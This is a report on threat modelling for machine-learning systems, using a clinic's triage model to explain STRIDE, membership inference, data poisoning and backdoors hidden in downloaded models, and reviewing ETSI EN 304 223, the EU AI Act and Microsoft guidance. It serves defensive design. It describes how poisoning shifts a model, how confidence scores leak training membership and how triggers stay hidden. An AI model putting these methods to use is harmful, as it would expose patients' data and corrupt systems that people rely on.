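# Threat modelling for machine-learning systems: membership inference, model obfuscation and data poisoning at the design stage

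## Threat modelling, and what changes when a system learns from data

Threat modelling means finding and ranking the ways someone could attack a system, and choosing what to do about them. A system's builders do this while they are still designing it and again after each major change. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) traces the company's first written method to a 1999 internal paper by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg. The main reason to start early is that a designer can change a drawing in an afternoon, whereas changing a finished interface means changing every program that relies on it.

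Machine-learning systems find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They face the same attacks as other software, and some additional ones. An outsider may work out whose records were used to build the system, plant examples that change what it does, or hide harmful behaviour in a component that passes every test. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, attributes these weaknesses to the "statistical, data-based nature" of such systems. The reason is easiest to see after threat modelling a system without machine learning.

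### Four questions

Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling for Microsoft's development process, organises the work around four questions in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024). The first is "What are we working on?" The team answers it with a shared picture of the system, usually a diagram, that covers only the part they are changing now. The second question, "What can go wrong?", is worded plainly enough for people with no security training to join in.

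"What are we going to do about it?" has four possible answers. A team can mitigate a threat by adding a control, eliminate it by dropping the feature, transfer the risk to someone else, such as an insurer, or accept it. Shostack gives an example of elimination in which a sign-up process collects pictures of identity documents that nobody uses again. If the team removes that step, it no longer has to guard the pictures.

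The last question, "Did we do a good job?", is the hardest to answer. A team can check that it drew a diagram, recorded threats and made the fixes it promised, but it may still have overlooked the most important threat. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006) conceded in *Threat Modeling* that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) still found no agreed benchmark.

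### A booking service without a model

A clinic, for example, might let patients request appointments online. A patient fills in a form with a name, a date of birth and a description of symptoms. The booking application checks the form and writes the request to a database. A receptionist reads the requests and offers times.

A data-flow diagram shows a system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties and the data that moves between them. In the usual symbols, the patient and the receptionist are rectangles, the application is a circle, the database is a pair of parallel lines, and the data flows are arrows. The diagram has to include the receptionist, who reads the requests from the database, because Hernan and colleagues treat a data store that nobody reads as a sign that the diagram is incomplete.

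One more line, a dotted one, separates the patient from the application. It marks a trust boundary, where data passes between parties that the clinic trusts to different degrees. The patient's browser is outside the clinic's control, so a check that runs only there provides no protection. An attacker can bypass the web page and send the application whatever he likes.

To find what can go wrong at that line, the team can use STRIDE, a checklist of six software threats whose initials make up the name. Hernan and colleagues apply all six to processes. They apply tampering, information disclosure and denial of service to data flows and data stores, and spoofing and repudiation to outside parties. For the booking form the result might look like this:

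| Threat | Meaning | Example at the boundary | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A stranger books under a patient's name | Login with a code sent to the patient's phone |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters the form on its way to the clinic | Encrypted connection that detects changes |
| Repudiation | Denying one's own action | A patient cancels a slot and later denies it | Time-stamped log of each account's actions |
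| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people with no right to it | Editing the request number in the address bar opens another patient's form | Ownership check on every request |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | A script submits 100,000 forms overnight | Limit on forms per account |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one was not given | Text typed in the symptoms box runs as an administrator's database command | Strict separation of input from commands |

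Every row ends in a control that somebody can write, test and repair. This reflects the origin of the table of threats per element, which came from an analysis of past software vulnerabilities. Shostack did not claim the table was universal; it concentrates on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE to beginners but warns that a team relying on it alone may miss important design flaws. The same guidance now lists machine-learning models and training data among the assets to protect, and later versions of STRIDE add threats specific to them.

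### The same service with a trained model

Now suppose the clinic wants urgent requests at the top of the receptionist's list. It has 40,000 old requests, and a nurse has marked each one urgent or routine. These are the training data, and the nurse's marks are the labels. A model is a function that takes a form and returns an answer, and a large set of numbers, called weights, determines how it behaves. Training adjusts the weights until the model's answers on the old requests come close to the nurse's.

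The measure of closeness is the loss, a number that is zero when the model's answer matches the label and grows as the two diverge. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the whole procedure in one line:

f* = argmin Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), with f ranging over F

Here xᵢ is an old request, yᵢ its label, ℓ the loss, and F the set of functions the model could learn. Training selects the function f* with the smallest total loss over the training data. If chest pain raises a request's predicted urgency, that is because of the training examples, not because someone wrote a rule about it.

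With fewer records, the clinic would probably download a model that someone else had trained and fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on the clinic's own requests. Either way, the finished model returns an answer with a confidence score, such as "urgent, 0.93". The clinic shows this on the confirmation page, which makes the booking form a query interface, where people can submit inputs to the model and see its outputs.

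The diagram now also needs the nurse, the store of old requests, the training process, the file of weights and, if the clinic fine-tunes an existing model, that model's publisher. New trust boundaries separate the clinic from the publisher and from any outside supplier of data. Most of these additions belong to stages of the machine-learning life cycle before the website is running. The full cycle consists of design, data collection and labelling, training and testing, deployment, operation and the model's retirement.

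*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) lists questions about these stages, including whether the data came from trustworthy sources, whether the team trained the model in an isolated environment, how the running model gets its input, and who checks that input. A team that diagrams only the live service will have no reason to ask about the data sources or the training environment.

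### Five differences

**People who supply training data help determine how the model behaves.** If a labelling contractor marks every request that mentions a certain pharmacy as urgent, the model will tend to move such requests up the queue, though no programmer wrote that rule. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds chosen examples to the training data, either to make the model less accurate overall or to cause a specific mistake that benefits the attacker. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats the people who create and label data as having direct influence over the model. If the clinic also retrains the model every month on new requests, anyone who can fill in the form has that influence too.

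Barreno and colleagues calculated how much data an attacker needs to exert this influence in a very simple case. Their detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training data, accepts whatever falls inside, and retrains on what it accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept a forbidden point keeps submitting points at the edge of the sphere, on the side nearest the target, and the centre drifts that way. If the detector starts with N honest points, moving the centre by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) malicious ones. With 1,000 honest points, that is about 1,720 to move one radius and 6,390 to move two. The calculation assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data, so the attacker would need more points if honest users also contributed. The formula does not apply to real models, which are far more complicated, but the question of how much data an attacker must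 control is still relevant to them.

**Normal outputs can leak training data even when no access control has failed.** An insurer with a copy of an applicant's form could submit it through the public page, see a confidence of 0.99 where similar forms get 0.80, and infer that the clinic had once treated the applicant. This is membership inference, an attack that works out whether a given record was in a model's training data. It does harm when membership is itself secret, as it would be if the clinic had trained the model only on patients of its HIV service. The attack is possible because training lowers the loss on the training records, which can leave the model more confident about them than about new ones. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that a model's decision boundary, the line between its "yes" and its "no", might reveal confidential facts about the training data. The ownership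 check in the information-disclosure row of the clinic's table offers little help, because the insurer would pass it by viewing only the score for a form he submitted himself.

**A learned defect lies in the model's weights, so there is no faulty line of code to find and patch.** If a model rates any request containing the word "telescope" as urgent, an engineer who opens the weights file will find only numbers. Retraining may remove the fault, but it can change other answers too. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that other code often depended on a model's outputs having a particular distribution. Some teams had to run old and new versions side by side until the new one had processed enough data. Exploitable flaws therefore often stayed in service for a long time. Evtimov, Cui and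 colleagues had more success leaving the model unchanged and placing separate checks around it, which engineers could update quickly.

The telescope fault could be an accident or a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so a test set without the trigger will not reveal the backdoor. Model obfuscation is a broader term that standards use without defining. Here it means concealing harmful code or behaviour in a model so that inspection and ordinary tests miss it. This includes hiding a backdoor, or hiding a malicious program in the file that holds the weights.

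**Attacks succeed with some probability.** A patient trying to jump the queue might find that one rewording in five turns "routine" into "urgent". If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, in five tries and about 99% in twenty. How many attempts the form allows is therefore a security decision. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers who knew every detail of a system seldom succeeded immediately, and they suggest cutting off users after several suspicious inputs. They also point out that ordinary software has intermittent bugs, so the difference is partly one of degree. But some error is normal for a model. Breier and colleagues observe that the probability of a correct result never reaches 1, and that the range of inputs makes exhaustive testing hard or impossible. The clinic has to decide what rate it can tolerate and how it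 will notice a rise. According to the NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, it cannot rely on the model to report one.

**The attack can be complete before deployment.** A publisher who plants a backdoor in a free model has done all the difficult work before the clinic downloads it, so login codes and form limits on the live site come too late to prevent it. Conventional software has a similar weakness in the libraries it imports, and Microsoft tells designers to question the assumption that open-source components contain no malicious code. But reviewers can inspect a library's code more easily than a model's learned parameters.

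### Goal, knowledge and access

The insurer, the contractor and the publisher want different things and can reach different parts of the system, so designers need a more precise description than "an attacker". Barreno and colleagues, whom Breier and colleagues credit with the first ideas on threat modelling for machine learning, classify attacks along three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter training through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe the trained system without affecting its training. Specificity ranges from a single chosen target to any target. Security violation separates attacks on integrity, in which something harmful passes as normal, from attacks on availability, which cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. The paper discusses the attacker's knowledge separately.

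Later work arranged this material by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) extends the earlier taxonomy to the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and adds privacy to the possible violations. Vassilev and colleagues pair capability with access, meaning the parts of the system an attacker can reach: the training data, the weights or only the query interface.

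Threat models classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the weights. A gray-box attacker typically knows the kind of model and the features it uses, and can collect similar data to train a substitute model and practise attacks on it. A black-box attacker has little beyond the system's outputs, though Biggio and Roli caution that "zero knowledge" is an exaggeration, since anyone who knows what a system is for can guess roughly what data it was trained on.

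In the clinic's case, the insurer wants to learn one fact about one person, knows what is on that person's form, and can access only the public page. The contractor wants certain patients seen sooner, knows the labelling instructions and can change labels, but may never see the finished model. The publisher may not know that the clinic exists, but has had full access to the weights.

Design choices affect two of the three attributes, the attacker's knowledge and access. If the clinic announces which open model it fine-tuned, attackers can practise on that model, a risk that the NCSC asks teams to weigh before they publish details. Secrecy is weak protection, however, and Barreno and colleagues assume, as is standard practice, that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. Biggio and Roli use the white-box case to estimate the worst damage an attack could do, which gives the clinic a baseline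 before it relies on secrecy. Access is easier to restrict. Only the receptionist needs the confidence score, so the clinic could remove it from the confirmation page. The insurer would then have to guess the score from how soon the appointment came.

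## The European standard EN 304 223 and what it asks for

EN 304 223 is a European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. ETSI, one of the three standards organisations that the European Union officially recognises, adopted it on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles, ranging from staff training to the disposal of old models, each with numbered provisions. The third principle covers threat modelling, and several others give design teams tasks for addressing particular threats. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

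### From a British consultation to a European standard

The text began as a draft code of practice in the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, a consultation that ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024. The draft built on guidelines that the NCSC had published with foreign partner agencies in November 2023. The government based its case for the code partly on a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no security practices specific to AI, and another 13% were unsure.

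The draft required whoever built or ran a system to model the threats to it as part of managing risk. Builders also had to document attackers' possible motives and the routes of attack that matched them, and an auditor could have asked to see this document.

The final version, the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, came out on 31 January 2025. In the consultation, 80% of respondents had supported the overall plan and between 83% and 90% had supported each principle, but the government still rewrote the principle on threat modelling. The rewrite reduced the paperwork by replacing the compulsory list of motives and routes with a sentence naming data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as attacks that a threat model should address. Model inversion infers sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs.

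ETSI published its version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. Scott Cadzow, chair of the responsible ETSI committee, described it in a slide presentation as based on the UK consultation. Between September and December 2025, ETSI put the specification through a formal approval procedure with the national standards bodies to make it a European standard. Those bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The sentence about the three attacks stayed the same throughout.

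### Who has to act

ETSI assigns most duties to three roles. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system. A System Operator deploys or maintains it. A Data Custodian controls who may use the data and is responsible for its integrity. One organisation can hold all three roles. The clinic with the online booking form would, because it fine-tunes a downloaded model, runs the result on its own website and controls the old requests it trains on. The publisher of the downloaded model is also a Developer.

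The labelling contractor's role is harder to determine, because he affects the integrity of the data without controlling its use. Whatever his role, provision 5.1.2-7 requires the clinic to carry out due diligence on any external provider it works with. A website that only hosts other people's models may have no duties, because the UK government says that organisations that offer or sell models without developing or deploying them are unlikely to be within the scope of its code. A clinic that downloads a model from such a site therefore has no reason to assume that the site has checked it.

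The principle on threat modelling applies mainly to Developers and System Operators. Data Custodians have a different duty at the design stage. Under provision 5.1.2-5, they must ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. If the clinic had trained its model only on data from patients of its HIV service, the custodian would have to consider whether the public should be able to use that model through a web form.

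### "Shall" and "should"

Under Provision 5.1.3-1, Developers and System Operators "shall analyse threats and manage ...". The provision also states that threat modelling "should include regular reviews and updates" and should address AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference.

ETSI's advice to people who write standards gives the two verbs fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone who claims to follow the standard has to meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, which ETSI expects people to follow unless they have a strong reason not to. ETSI allows "must" only in quotations.

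Suppose the clinic's only threat analysis is the STRIDE table for its booking form. It can argue that this analysis meets the first sentence. If it has ignored membership inference, it has departed from a recommendation and ought to have a good reason, for instance that all its training data were already public. An assessor could ask for the reason, but the omission alone would not breach a requirement of this provision.

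Other provisions narrow that freedom more for some attacks than for others. Under 5.1.2-2, Developers and System Operators shall design systems to withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs and includes data poisoning as one type, so a team can hardly meet 5.1.2-2 without considering poisoning. Membership inference is different because it does not manipulate anything; the insurer only submits an ordinary form. ETSI classes model inversion as a privacy attack but does not define membership inference.

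Protection against privacy attacks therefore depends more on recommendations. Besides 5.1.3-1, these include 5.2.5-4, under which Developers should check that a model's outputs do not let users reverse engineer the training data. The 2024 draft was more direct, recommending that outputs contain only the information needed downstream, without extra data that could help someone refine an attack. A designer at the clinic who read that would probably have thought of the confidence score on the confirmation page.

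The difference between the verbs is easy to overlook. TechForge (2026), in a report published the day after ETSI announced the standard, wrote that organisations "must conduct threat modelling" that addresses membership inference and model obfuscation. This wording turns a recommendation into a duty and adds a subject that the provision does not mention. The same report presented other recommendations as obligations, including the analysis of logs for gradual changes in behaviour and new security tests after every major update. All of this may be good practice, and a customer could write it into a contract, but the standard does not require it.

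### What "model obfuscation" could mean

The phrase "model obfuscation" occurs once in EN 304 223, in the introduction's list of security risks that set AI apart from traditional software. The list also includes data poisoning, indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a language model reads, such as a web page) and differences in how organisations manage data. ETSI tells its authors never to put requirements in an introduction, so the phrase creates no duty.

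Nobody involved seems to have defined "model obfuscation". ETSI took the list containing the term from the UK code, whose glossary has no entry for it, and the term appears to have entered the text after the 2024 consultation. ETSI (2026) repeated it in the announcement of the standard without explaining it. The British trade association techUK wrote "model manipulation" instead in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, perhaps because its staff also found the original term unclear.

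The phrase could mean that an attacker hides harmful code or behaviour inside a model. This reading fits the items listed near it, since data poisoning and prompt injection are both attacks.

Another possible reading of "obfuscation" is opacity. The sentence is about how AI differs from ordinary software, and unreadable weights are a real difference. The list also includes data management, which is not an attack, so the other items need not be attacks either. The UK code also refers readers to an appendix of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* for further examples, and NIST lists increased opacity there. However, "obfuscation" normally implies that somebody is obscuring something, whereas large models are opaque without anyone's effort.

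"Obfuscation" could also have its usual programming meaning, which is scrambling a product to protect it. A company that ships a model inside a phone app may encrypt the weights or disguise the model's structure so that competitors cannot copy it. That is a defence, so listing it as a risk would be strange unless the worry was that scrambling also stops buyers from inspecting what they have bought.

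Researchers use the term "obfuscated gradients" for something unrelated. A gradient shows how small changes to an input would change the model's loss, and attackers use it to construct inputs that the model gets wrong. Some defences obscure the gradient, which can make a model look harder to attack than it is.

This report uses "model obfuscation" to mean harmful code or behaviour hidden in a model. The standard's text does not settle the meaning, but this reading fits the neighbouring items and is practical for a design team. The team can identify who could plant the behaviour, where the model enters the system, and what checks it could make at that point. Opacity still matters because it makes the hiding possible, but a team cannot draw it on a data-flow diagram as an attacker. If a supplier claims to have dealt with "model obfuscation", the team should ask which meaning the supplier intends.

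### Provisions that become design work

Seven of the standard's requirements connect a threat to a specific task, and all seven use "shall". In the table, an API is an interface through which other programs can send requests to a system.

| Provision | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1.1 | Developer and System Operator | Repeat the threat modelling when a setting is added or changed |
| 5.1.3-1.2 | Developer | Manage the risks of functions that the system does not need |
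| 5.1.3-2 | Developer, then System Operator | Pass on threats that the Developer cannot resolve |
| 5.2.2-2 | Developer with an API open to outsiders | Apply controls against attacks through the API, such as a limit on the rate of queries |
| 5.2.3-3 | Developer and System Operator | Re-run evaluations on released models before using them |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Developer | Release cryptographic hashes of model components supplied to others |
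| 5.2.4-2 | Developer | Record where public training data came from, how it was obtained and how the model uses it |

Provision 5.1.3-1.1 calls for new threat modelling when a system's settings change. The clinic, for example, might decide to show patients the confidence score or to switch on monthly retraining. Either change could seem minor, but showing the score makes membership inference easier, and monthly retraining makes poisoning easier. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), written to accompany the technical specification, gives similar examples, including a change to the detection threshold of a fraud-detection system.

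**Unused functions.** The model that the clinic downloads might accept images as well as text. If the booking form needs only text, the image function gives attackers another way in, and nobody at the clinic will have considered what a malicious image could do. The ETSI guide recommends disabling such functions or blocking access to them. The requirement itself is only to "manage" the risk, so a Developer could keep the function and justify other controls.

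If the publisher knows that its model might reveal facts about individual training records and cannot fix this, it has to tell the clinic. The clinic then has to include the threat in its own threat model and inform its users. The standard recommends, but does not require, that the message describe the risk, its possible impact and what to do about it. That much detail could also help an attacker, and the provision contains no guidance on how much to disclose.

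The clinic can use a cryptographic hash to check a model it downloads from elsewhere. The hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different string. The publisher releases the hash of its weights file, and the clinic computes the hash of its downloaded copy and compares the two. A match is strong evidence that nobody altered the file on the way, provided that the clinic got the published hash from somewhere an attacker could not also change. The hashes will also match if the publisher planted a backdoor before computing the hash, so a match is not evidence that the file was harmless to begin with.

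Provision 5.2.3-3 requires the clinic to re-run evaluations on the model instead of relying on the publisher's results. ETSI does not specify which evaluations. Re-running the publisher's own tests would confirm the advertised accuracy, but it is less clear whether any such test can find a backdoor. If a model is poorly documented or poorly secured, 5.2.3-2 also requires the System Operator to be able to give a written justification for using it, such as the lack of another supplier.

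**Records of public data.** Provision 5.2.4-2 requires Developers to keep a general account of where public training data came from. ETSI's reason is that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", so Developers will need the record to investigate. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends, but does not require, that the record include at least the page's address and the time of download. Suppose a Developer learns that someone inserted malicious text into a web page between 3 and 9 March. It would need both details to check whether its copy dates from that week.

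The 2024 draft required Developers and those in charge of data to validate that public training data would not compromise security. That would have been a much stronger duty, and perhaps an impossible one for a large collection of web pages. The final text still requires data to be checked and cleaned (5.2.1-4.1). The clinic's own 40,000 requests are not public, so 5.2.4-2 does not apply to them, but the requirement to keep an audit trail of datasets (5.1.2-3) does.

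**Limits on queries.** A rate limit helps more against attacks that need many queries. The attack in the example based on Barreno and colleagues' detector needs about 1,720 malicious points. If each account could submit five forms a day, one account would need 344 days to supply them, and twenty accounts would need a little over 17. The limit's value therefore depends on how well the clinic controls who can open an account. It would do very little against the insurer, who needs one form for the applicant and perhaps a dozen similar ones for comparison. Any limit that ordinary patients could tolerate would let him finish within days.

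The provision covers an API offered to external customers or collaborators, and ETSI defines an API as a means for software systems to communicate with each other. It may therefore not cover a web page that patients fill in by hand, even though an attacker can easily write a program to fill it in.

### No measure of success

EN 304 223 does not specify how well a control has to work. It requires systems to "withstand" adversarial attacks, but no model resists all of them, and the standard sets no success rate above which an attack counts as a design failure. If one rewording in five gets a routine request marked as urgent, the clinic cannot tell from the standard whether that is acceptable. The standard also sets no limit on the share of training records that a membership inference attack may identify, and no minimum effort that testers must make to identify them. It does not prescribe a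 threat modelling method either.

This is a weakness by ETSI's own advice to authors, which is that every requirement should be testable, at least in principle. ETSI gives the example of a device that shall respond "immediately", which can't be tested until the author specifies a time, such as "within 30ms". "Withstand" has the same defect. ETSI also warns against the construction "shall be aggregated" because it leaves unclear who or what has to act. The threat-modelling process in 5.1.3-1.1 "shall be conducted", but the provision doesn't specify by whom, so the reader has to infer the actors from the heading of the principle.

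Some of this looseness is reasonable, because the same provisions apply to a shop's chatbot and to a system that blocks payments, and an error rate that is harmless in one could do serious damage in the other. Attack methods also change faster than standards do. Under 5.1.3-1.3, System Operators choose controls according to cost and their organisation's tolerance for risk, so in practice each organisation sets its own threshold. ETSI acknowledges in 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls are applied.

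Still, ETSI could have required each organisation to set and record its own numerical tolerances. The closest requirement is provision 5.1.2-1, under which anyone deciding whether to create an AI system has to document the security risks and the strategies for mitigating them. A careful team could record its tolerances there, including how many training records it is prepared to see exposed.

The guide offers more help with method, advising teams to document the likelihood and severity of each threat and suggesting that they combine STRIDE with public catalogues of attacks on AI, such as MITRE ATLAS. None of this is binding, because the guide is a technical report, and ETSI's *Requirements*, a help page for authors, says such reports may contain only information. The guide also excludes from its scope how to verify that a system conforms.

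### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is law, and Article 15 is its main provision on cybersecurity. The article applies to high-risk systems, chiefly those in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement. Annex III also includes systems that triage emergency patients, so the clinic would need to find out whether sorting appointment requests by urgency counts.

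As adopted, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life cycle. The attacks it names are manipulation of the training data, manipulation of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, confidentiality attacks, and exploitation of flaws in the model. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks.

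The Act is stricter than EN 304 223 in that it requires measures against the attacks it names, while the standard recommends that a threat model address them. The Act also mentions pre-trained components, which comes closer to the problem of hidden behaviour in a downloaded model than anything in provision 5.1.3-1. The article does not name membership inference or model inversion, but they presumably count as confidentiality attacks. The Act is no more precise than the standard about thresholds. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no comparable figure for resistance to attack.

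These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the systems in Annex III, but the European Parliament adopted an amending law in June 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for those systems to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. For high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, the duties start in August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mostly give the EU more time.

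Following EN 304 223 will not by itself prove compliance with Article 15. The EU uses harmonised standards for that purpose. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. ETSI states this in the foreword of such standards, but EN 304 223 has no such statement. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also lists no EU directive or regulation linked to the standard.

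The AI Act still had no harmonised cybersecurity standard when AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, issued guidance to help companies in the meantime. AESIA described the harmonised standards as awaiting approval. There may have been progress since, because the guidance predates the June amendment, but the postponement gives the drafters more time.

A company that wants to show that it follows EN 304 223 has no official way to do so. In the standard's introduction, ETSI refers readers to TS 104 216 for guidance on evaluating systems against the provisions. In January 2026 techUK reported that this document was still in development, and ETSI does not appear to have published it since. TS 104 008, which ETSI (2026) released that month, is easy to confuse with it, but describes a general method for continuously checking AI systems that change through updates and retraining. It does not supply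 the missing tests for EN 304 223.

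## Adapting STRIDE to machine learning: Microsoft's guidance and its successors

Under EN 304 223, teams must analyse threats but can choose their method. One option is *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), published six years before ETSI adopted the standard. It extends Microsoft's design reviews, which use STRIDE, to machine learning. It was written to help security engineers and data scientists, who seldom have each other's skills, discuss threats in meetings without retraining.

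### Assume that the data is poisoned

Marshall and colleagues told reviewers to assume that an attacker had compromised both the training data and the organisation that supplied it. This brought training-data stores, and the computers that host them, into the threat model. They considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there was no standard way to detect it and many teams trained on unchecked public data. In one of their examples, a company collects oil-futures data from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the data, so the company's next model is trained on false figures even though nobody has touched the company's own systems.

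A team that assumes prevention has failed needs to know how it would notice the problem and recover. Many of the questions Marshall and colleagues added to the design review are about detection and recovery. Six are shortened below, with answers the clinic with the online booking form might give.

| Review question | Possible answer at the clinic |
|---|---|
| If someone poisoned your data, how would you know? | Nobody compares this month's labels with last month's |
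| Who can contribute to the training data? | The labelling contractor and, with monthly retraining, anyone who can fill in the form |
| Could you trace a bad record to its source and return to an earlier model? | Only if the clinic logs who labelled what and keeps old weights |
| Does the model return raw confidence scores? | Yes, on the confirmation page |
| Can someone use the model to infer that a person was in the training data? | The insurer can try |
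| Do you use models that third parties built? | Yes, and the clinic knows little about the publisher |

The document also lists eleven threats. It compares each to an attack on ordinary software and, for most, gives countermeasures and a severity rating. Severity runs from Low through Moderate and Important to Critical. Microsoft rated targeted poisoning, which makes the model err on chosen cases, as Critical and indiscriminate poisoning, which makes the model worse overall, as Important.

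Marshall and colleagues gave membership inference no severity rating. "This is a privacy issue, not a security issue," they wrote, so privacy staff would lead any response. They recommended research into differential privacy, a training guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the model. But a team that sorts threats by severity can easily overlook one without a rating. Separating privacy from security is also awkward for a team that follows EN 304 223, a cybersecurity standard that lists membership inference among the attacks to address.

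Microsoft (2023) later added AI to the table it uses to rate reported vulnerabilities, and a triage list from Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) now refers readers to that table. In the updated table, membership inference has a rating, and the rating for poisoning depends on whom the model affects.

| Attack | 2019 guidance | Later severity table |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted data poisoning | Critical | Critical if the model affects other users, Low if it affects only the attacker |
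| Backdoor from a training provider | Critical | Same ratings as poisoning |
| Recovering training records | Important, or Critical for personal data | Important for confidential data, otherwise Moderate or Low |
| Membership inference | None | Moderate for confidential data, otherwise Low |

Microsoft's rating of Moderate for membership inference seems too low for a model trained only on patients of an HIV service. Membership reveals the diagnosis, so the attack does the same harm as attribute inference, in which an attacker knows part of a record and infers the rest. Microsoft rates attribute inference Important for the same confidential data. A clinic that uses Microsoft's table should adjust the rating to what membership would reveal. It would also have to set its own threshold, because Microsoft counts an inference attack only if the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence/accuracy"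 and gives no figure.

### From training data to prompts

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an expansion of its secure development process for AI, with threat modelling first on the list of new topics. The company's current advice, in *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, is mostly about language models and agents, which are programs that let a model take actions such as sending an email. Training data is no longer its main concern. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, so a sentence in a retrieved document can act as a command. Teams should therefore treat the step that assembles the prompt as a security boundary.

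Teams now begin by listing what they want to protect, including users' safety and trust in the system's answers. They also consider accidents, such as a user relying on a wrong answer, and decide in advance which actions the system must never take.

Microsoft advises ranking risks by impact, rather than by the common method of multiplying impact by likelihood, because a failure that happens once in a million interactions could happen thousands of times a day in a product with users worldwide. It recommends using likelihood only to shape the response, with automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare ones. At a clinic that receives 100 forms a day, a one-in-a-million failure would occur about once in 27 years if patients triggered it only by chance. But an attacker who knows which word triggers a backdoor can cause the failure on the first try, so the advice makes sense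 for deliberate attacks even at a small clinic.

As a result of the change of focus, the new guidance mentions data poisoning and model inversion only once each, in a table comparing AI with traditional systems, and never mentions membership inference. The 2019 document is still in use, however. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a short guide for engineering teams, links to it for applications that handle sensitive data. The 2019 document is more useful than the new guidance for the clinic, which trains a classifier on patients' records.

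### Where the categories fit badly

STRIDE has a category for each of the three attacks, but the category's usual control often fails to stop the attack.

Membership inference is information disclosure, for which the usual remedy is access control, but that does not stop the insurer, who is allowed to see the score he uses. Microsoft's severity table separates disclosure through a model's legitimate interface from disclosure through other routes, such as a badly configured storage account. A team that goes through the diagram one element at a time can easily miss the problem, because the store of old requests is locked and the answer sent to the browser contains only a label and a number, so neither looks like a leak.

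Poisoning is tampering, but the attacker often has permission to add data. As Microsoft puts it, "Attackers don't need to compromise datasets when they are free to contribute to them." If the labelling contractor signs his work, the signature proves that the labels came from him but not that they are correct, so the team has to examine the labels. One countermeasure on the 2019 list, Reject on Negative Impact, compares models trained with and without a batch of new examples and discards the batch if performance falls. This may catch someone trying to ruin the model, but it could miss a contractor who mislabels only the requests that mention one pharmacy, because those errors might hardly change overall performance.

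Poisoning can also have an effect that belongs to a different STRIDE category from the act itself. Microsoft gives the example of a login system that learns from poisoned data to accept a picture of a raccoon with a monocle as a valid user. The attacker tampers with the training data to spoof an identity months later. A team that considers spoofing only at the login page will not examine the training data.

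A hidden backdoor is tampering too, but if the publisher planted it, neither comparing hashes nor running ordinary tests is likely to reveal it. Marshall and colleagues offered little help for dealing with a backdoor once it was discovered. In their view, neither the model nor any training data from the malicious provider could then be trusted. To prevent the problem, they advised training all sensitive models in-house, which is expensive and may be impossible for an organisation with little data. A malicious program inside a model file fits STRIDE much better, as elevation of privilege, provided that the team has recognised that the file can run code.

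### STRIDE-AI: how each asset can fail

Mauri and Damiani observed in *STRIDE-AI* (2021) that Microsoft had never defined the security properties a machine-learning system should have. They proposed definitions and built a method around them, which they extended in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022). The method borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, a technique engineers use to find the ways a product could fail.

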